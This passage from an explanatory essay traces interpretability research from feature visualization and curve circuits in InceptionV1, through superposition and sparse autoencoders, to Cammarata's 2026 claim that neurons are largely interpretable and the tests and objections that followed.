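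A single picture can also mislead. For one unit, the method produced what looked like the tops of dogs' heads, with eyes. The researchers then generated a varied set of images that all excited the unit, and some of these had no eyes. They concluded that the unit responded mostly to the texture of fur. The photographs that excited it supported this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

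A saliency map shows which pixels of one image mattered, whereas these pictures show what a unit responds to in general. In a blog post with the same title, Google Research (2017) described how the responses change through the network, from edges to textures to patterns and parts of objects. But a list of what each unit detects is still a functional account, even if it covers thousands of small parts instead of one large network, because it leaves out how the units come to detect these things.

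### From units to circuits

In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah compared a network to a computer program in which every variable has a name but nobody knows how the program calculates it. He wrote that reverse engineering the network requires understanding the units first and then the weights that connect them.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined parts of InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. They called a group of features, together with the weights between them, a circuit. They made three claims, which they described as speculative: features are the basic elements of a network, each corresponding to a single unit or a weighted combination of units; people can understand the circuits that connect them; and similar features and circuits form in different networks. They had only anecdotal evidence for the third claim, such as units that detect curves in AlexNet,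 InceptionV1 and two other image networks.

The curve detectors were Olah and colleagues' best-supported example. Each one responds to a curve with a radius of about 60 pixels at a particular angle. They tested this with feature visualization, photographs and artificial drawings of curves. They also rotated the images, and as one detector stopped responding, the detector for the next angle started.

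The researchers then looked at the weights. Each curve detector receives signals from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, each through a 5 by 5 grid of weights. When the earlier detector has the same angle, the positive weights trace the shape of the curve. When it has the opposite angle, the weights along the curve are negative. The later detector is therefore active when many short pieces line up into one long curve.

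In the most convincing test, described in *Curve Circuits* (2021), members of the project set a network's weights by hand, using only this design. Its curve detectors responded much like the trained ones across a range of angles and radii. Many of the smaller weights in InceptionV1 remained unexplained, but the test suggests that they did not matter much for detecting curves.

Some circuits were more elaborate than seemed necessary. Many ImageNet classes are dog breeds, so InceptionV1 has many units for recognising them. Over several layers, one pathway detects dog heads facing left and another detects heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. Later units respond to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues were surprised that gradient descent had found this arrangement, since the network could have responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

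### The car detector, weight by weight

In the layer mixed4c, one unit detects cars. It responds to windows at the top of its patch of the image and wheels at the bottom. Here is a simplified version with three heights instead of a full grid and invented round numbers instead of the real weights.

| Position in the patch | Weight from the window detector | Weight from the wheel detector |
|---|---|---|
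| Top | 1 | −1 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | −1 | 1 |

With a bias of −1, the unit's total for four different images is:

- a car, with windows above wheels: 1 + 1 − 1 = 1
- a bicycle, with wheels at the bottom: 1 − 1 = 0
- a house, with windows at the top and bottom: 1 − 1 − 1 = −1
- an upside-down car: −1 − 1 − 1 = −3

The ReLU turns the negative totals into zero, so only the car excites the unit. One can also predict the effect of editing the weights. Swapping the top and bottom rows, for example, would make the unit detect upside-down cars. Olah and colleagues considered such predictions important because they make a claim about a circuit easy to refute. Many of InceptionV1's real connections pass through a narrow intermediate layer. To read these, the researchers took the shortcut of multiplying together the weights on either side of the layer, which ignores the ReLU in between.

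The car unit's strongest connections seemed to go to several units in the next layer that mainly detected dogs, although one would expect that layer to contain another car detector, perhaps a better one.

### Unit 55 and superposition

*Feature Visualization* had already shown a similar oddity in 2017. Unit 55 of the layer mixed4e responded to cats, foxes and cars. *Zoom In* described it as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues stressed that it "isn't responding to some commonality of cars and cat faces". They called units that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic.

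Polysemantic units make circuits very hard to read. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships, and nobody can adjust or interpret one of them separately.

Olah and colleagues suggested that the network represents several features with the same units so that it needs fewer units, which they called superposition. If cars and dogs rarely appear in the same image, the same units can represent both, and a later layer can still distinguish them. A layer with two units and three features shows how this could work. For simplicity, the units' outputs in this example can be negative as well as positive, and the three features are represented by directions 120 degrees apart.

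| Feature present | Output of first unit | Output of second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Cat | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| Dog | 0 | −1 |

A unit in the next layer checks for a feature by using that feature's row as its weights. When only a car is present, the car check gives 0.87² + 0.5² = 1. The cat check gives −0.75 + 0.25 = −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees, as does the dog check. A ReLU sets both negative values to zero, so the next layer recovers the car exactly.

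The method fails when features occur together. With a car and a cat, the two outputs are 0 and 1, and both checks give only 0.5. With all three features, the outputs cancel to 0. But if each feature appears independently in 1% of images, only about 1% of the images that contain any of them contain more than one. Larger layers can fit far more features. A layer with 500 units has only 500 directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of units.

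In this example, the second unit responds equally to cars and cats, much like unit 55. This grouping is arbitrary, because rotating all three directions by the same angle keeps the overlaps at −0.5 but makes each unit respond to a different mixture. If networks work this way, studying single units is close to useless. *Feature Visualization* found that random combinations of units often seemed interpretable, but less often than single units did, which is some evidence against the most extreme version of this idea.

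### Training a second network to read the first

People who accepted superposition had to find the features' directions before they could study anything else. Their main tool was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that takes the activity x of one layer, turns it into a much longer list of features f, and tries to reconstruct x from that list:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

reconstruction = Vf + c

Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise

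‖x − reconstruction‖² + λ × (sum of the values in f)

The second term is needed because many lists of features can produce the same activity. The three directions above add up to zero, so one car produces the same activity as two cars, a cat and a dog. The values in f add up to 1 in the first case and 4 in the second, so the penalty is smaller for the first. A larger λ makes the autoencoder use fewer features at a time but reconstruct the activity less accurately.

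Researchers then interpreted the autoencoder's features instead of the original units, and the approach became very popular for language models. Its weakness is that the autoencoder only approximates the network's activity. Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when researchers replaced the activity of a single layer with the best reconstructions then available, the language model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computation. Studying a circuit requires autoencoders in several layers at once, which could make the predictions even worse. As with Craven and Shavlik's decision trees in the 1990s, whatever the copy fails to reproduce may be what one wanted to explain.

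### "Already clean"

Nick Cammarata, who had worked on *Zoom In* at OpenAI, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. By then he was at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability products. In the essay, which he calls informal, he argues that he and much of the field had misread the evidence for superposition, and that people can study a network's own neurons directly.

Cammarata starts with the car circuit, which he and Olah found in 2019. It was the only example of superposition they showed, and the only one he saw. They had assumed that the dog units stored the car feature and that later units read it back out, but he now finds that no later unit reads that combination. In the three-feature example, this would be like having the two outputs but no unit that performs the car check, so there would be no reason to say that the layer stores cars. He thinks the network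 was combining and generalizing features in the ordinary way, and he doesn't know of anyone who has published a second circuit of the right kind.

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now believes that unit 55 responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. *Zoom In* had denied exactly this. The V shape could also fit the foxes, but it is harder to see how it explains the furry legs. Artificial drawings, like those Olah and colleagues used for curve detectors, would be a good way to check. If Cammarata is right, plain V shapes should excite the unit, and cats and cars should excite it much less without the V.

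Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from retraining the network. In the original InceptionV1, he and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable units in the last layer. He trained it again with architectural improvements developed since then to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret. The network had no more room than before, so superposition should have been just as necessary. He attributes the original network's poor interpretability to design problems that overloaded the later layers, and to weak tools that made it look worse.

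He then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Even the smallest were broadly legible, though they should have been the most tangled if lack of space causes superposition. A small network had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific kinds. Ease of interpretation is partly a matter of judgement, but a change from almost none to almost all is too large to explain that way. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an image network of this kind does not need superposition, but weaker evidence about language models, which have to store far more.

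Neurons in language models can have strongly negative as well as strongly positive outputs, so Cammarata calls each sign of a neuron's output a pole. In Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The same year, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* rated neurons in a small language model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0.

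These figures come from different models, tools and definitions, so they don't show that networks became 50 times clearer in three years. Cammarata illustrates how much the tool matters with a neuron that responds to the Titanic and also seemed to have several unrelated jobs. Many of these turned out to be cases where the word "boat" was about to come next, which the tool had missed because it used only the preceding words. The neuron also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether those count as the same job depends on how broadly one defines the job, and Cammarata warns against taking the percentages too precisely.

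He explains most of the remaining mixtures by a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends during training from what it first detected to related things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The finished neuron might look polysemantic on its own, but its training history connects the meanings. When he retrained InceptionV1 with its original design and followed the least legible neurons he could find, they too had extended to related things in reasonable ways. If this holds generally, following neurons through training would explain what looks arbitrary in the finished network.

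### Testing the idea on a language model

Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire published the technical results on 10 November 2026. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each layer's neurons form many groups, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

Tigges and colleagues first tested how many neurons matter at a time. For every token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Unlike earlier deletion experiments on image networks, this test removed different neurons for different inputs, so it shows that few neurons matter for any one token, but the rest may still matter for others.

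They describe the effect on the model's abilities as modest, and it is small compared with the damage Bushnaq described for autoencoders. But in Kaplan and colleagues' formula, loss is inversely proportional to computing raised to the power of 0.050, so a 2.9% higher loss corresponds to training with only a little over half the computing.

They also traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output. Most neurons had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest. Some had unrelated roles. For example, a neuron for Colorado occasionally responded to tornadoes.

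For their third test, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Tigges and colleagues then checked what another model could do with only the description:

- **Detection.** It could tell whether a passage would activate the neuron with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** It predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions in place of the deleted neuron recovered 73% of the damage that could be undone. If deleting a neuron did 10 units of damage, of which at most 8 were recoverable, this would mean recovering about 5.8.
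- **Writing.** It could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is fairly easy because random text usually has nothing to do with a neuron's subject. A description as broad as "American places" might score well for the Colorado neuron. The simulation test is much better because it measures whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses. It covers only strong activations, but Tigges and colleagues found that these account for most of the neurons' influence.

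### Share and number

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* took its sparsity figures from a single model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the first test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. The table gives the results for dense models, which have no separate experts.

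| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, so the number needed still rises a great deal. The share is a reasonable measure of how sparse a network is, but the number matters more to someone who wants to explain why a model chose a particular word, because nobody can read 286,000 neuron descriptions.

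inneratom-ai also found that the Goodfire test had left one expert alone, the one that processes every token. Counting its neurons, the test kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same limit. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted similar tokens together. None of this contradicts the claim that most neurons have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately.

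Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that OpenAI had discussed buying the company or partnering with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. That is a reason to want outside tests, which the use of open models makes possible. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised Goodfire's two texts but noted that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the methods work on models with secret designs. The same writer thought at least some of the work probably carries over.

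### Objections and a reply

Some readers called Cammarata's essay a major moment in the history of science. Others were less impressed, according to *Media Monitor*'s summary of the MIT Technology Review report of 19 October. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but saw little reason to change his overall view of the field.

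Potts's first point was fair in October, since Cammarata himself presented the essay as a working hypothesis. The point is less fair after the November study, although most of that study's measurements come from one model.

Hilton's objection is harder to answer. His figure of 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons whose function a person can name. Hilton seems to mean the share of the model's workings that anyone can explain, which also requires knowing how the neurons combine. Jonas and Kording knew what every transistor on their microprocessor did, but this did not tell them how the chip ran Donkey Kong.

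Cammarata largely accepts this. He told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far, that he was not offering a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question. He thinks the essay should give some hope to people working on AI safety, who have had little. That seems reasonable, because if single neurons mean something, researchers can at least start on the combinations without first training a second network, and they can check their findings against the original weights.

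### From complete explanation to practical uses

Explaining a whole network was always ambitious. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has quoted his co-founder Olah's remark that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". They contain vast tables of numbers that nobody designed.

By the time of the dispute over Cammarata's essay, one leading group had turned away from this goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote that over the previous year they had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to working on problems that, if solved, would directly help make advanced AI safe. They wanted to measure progress by experiment and to choose problems where their skills gave them an advantage.

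This may be partly why Nanda saw little in the essay to change his overall view. Legible neurons would make it easier to explain a whole network, but his team no longer aimed to do that.
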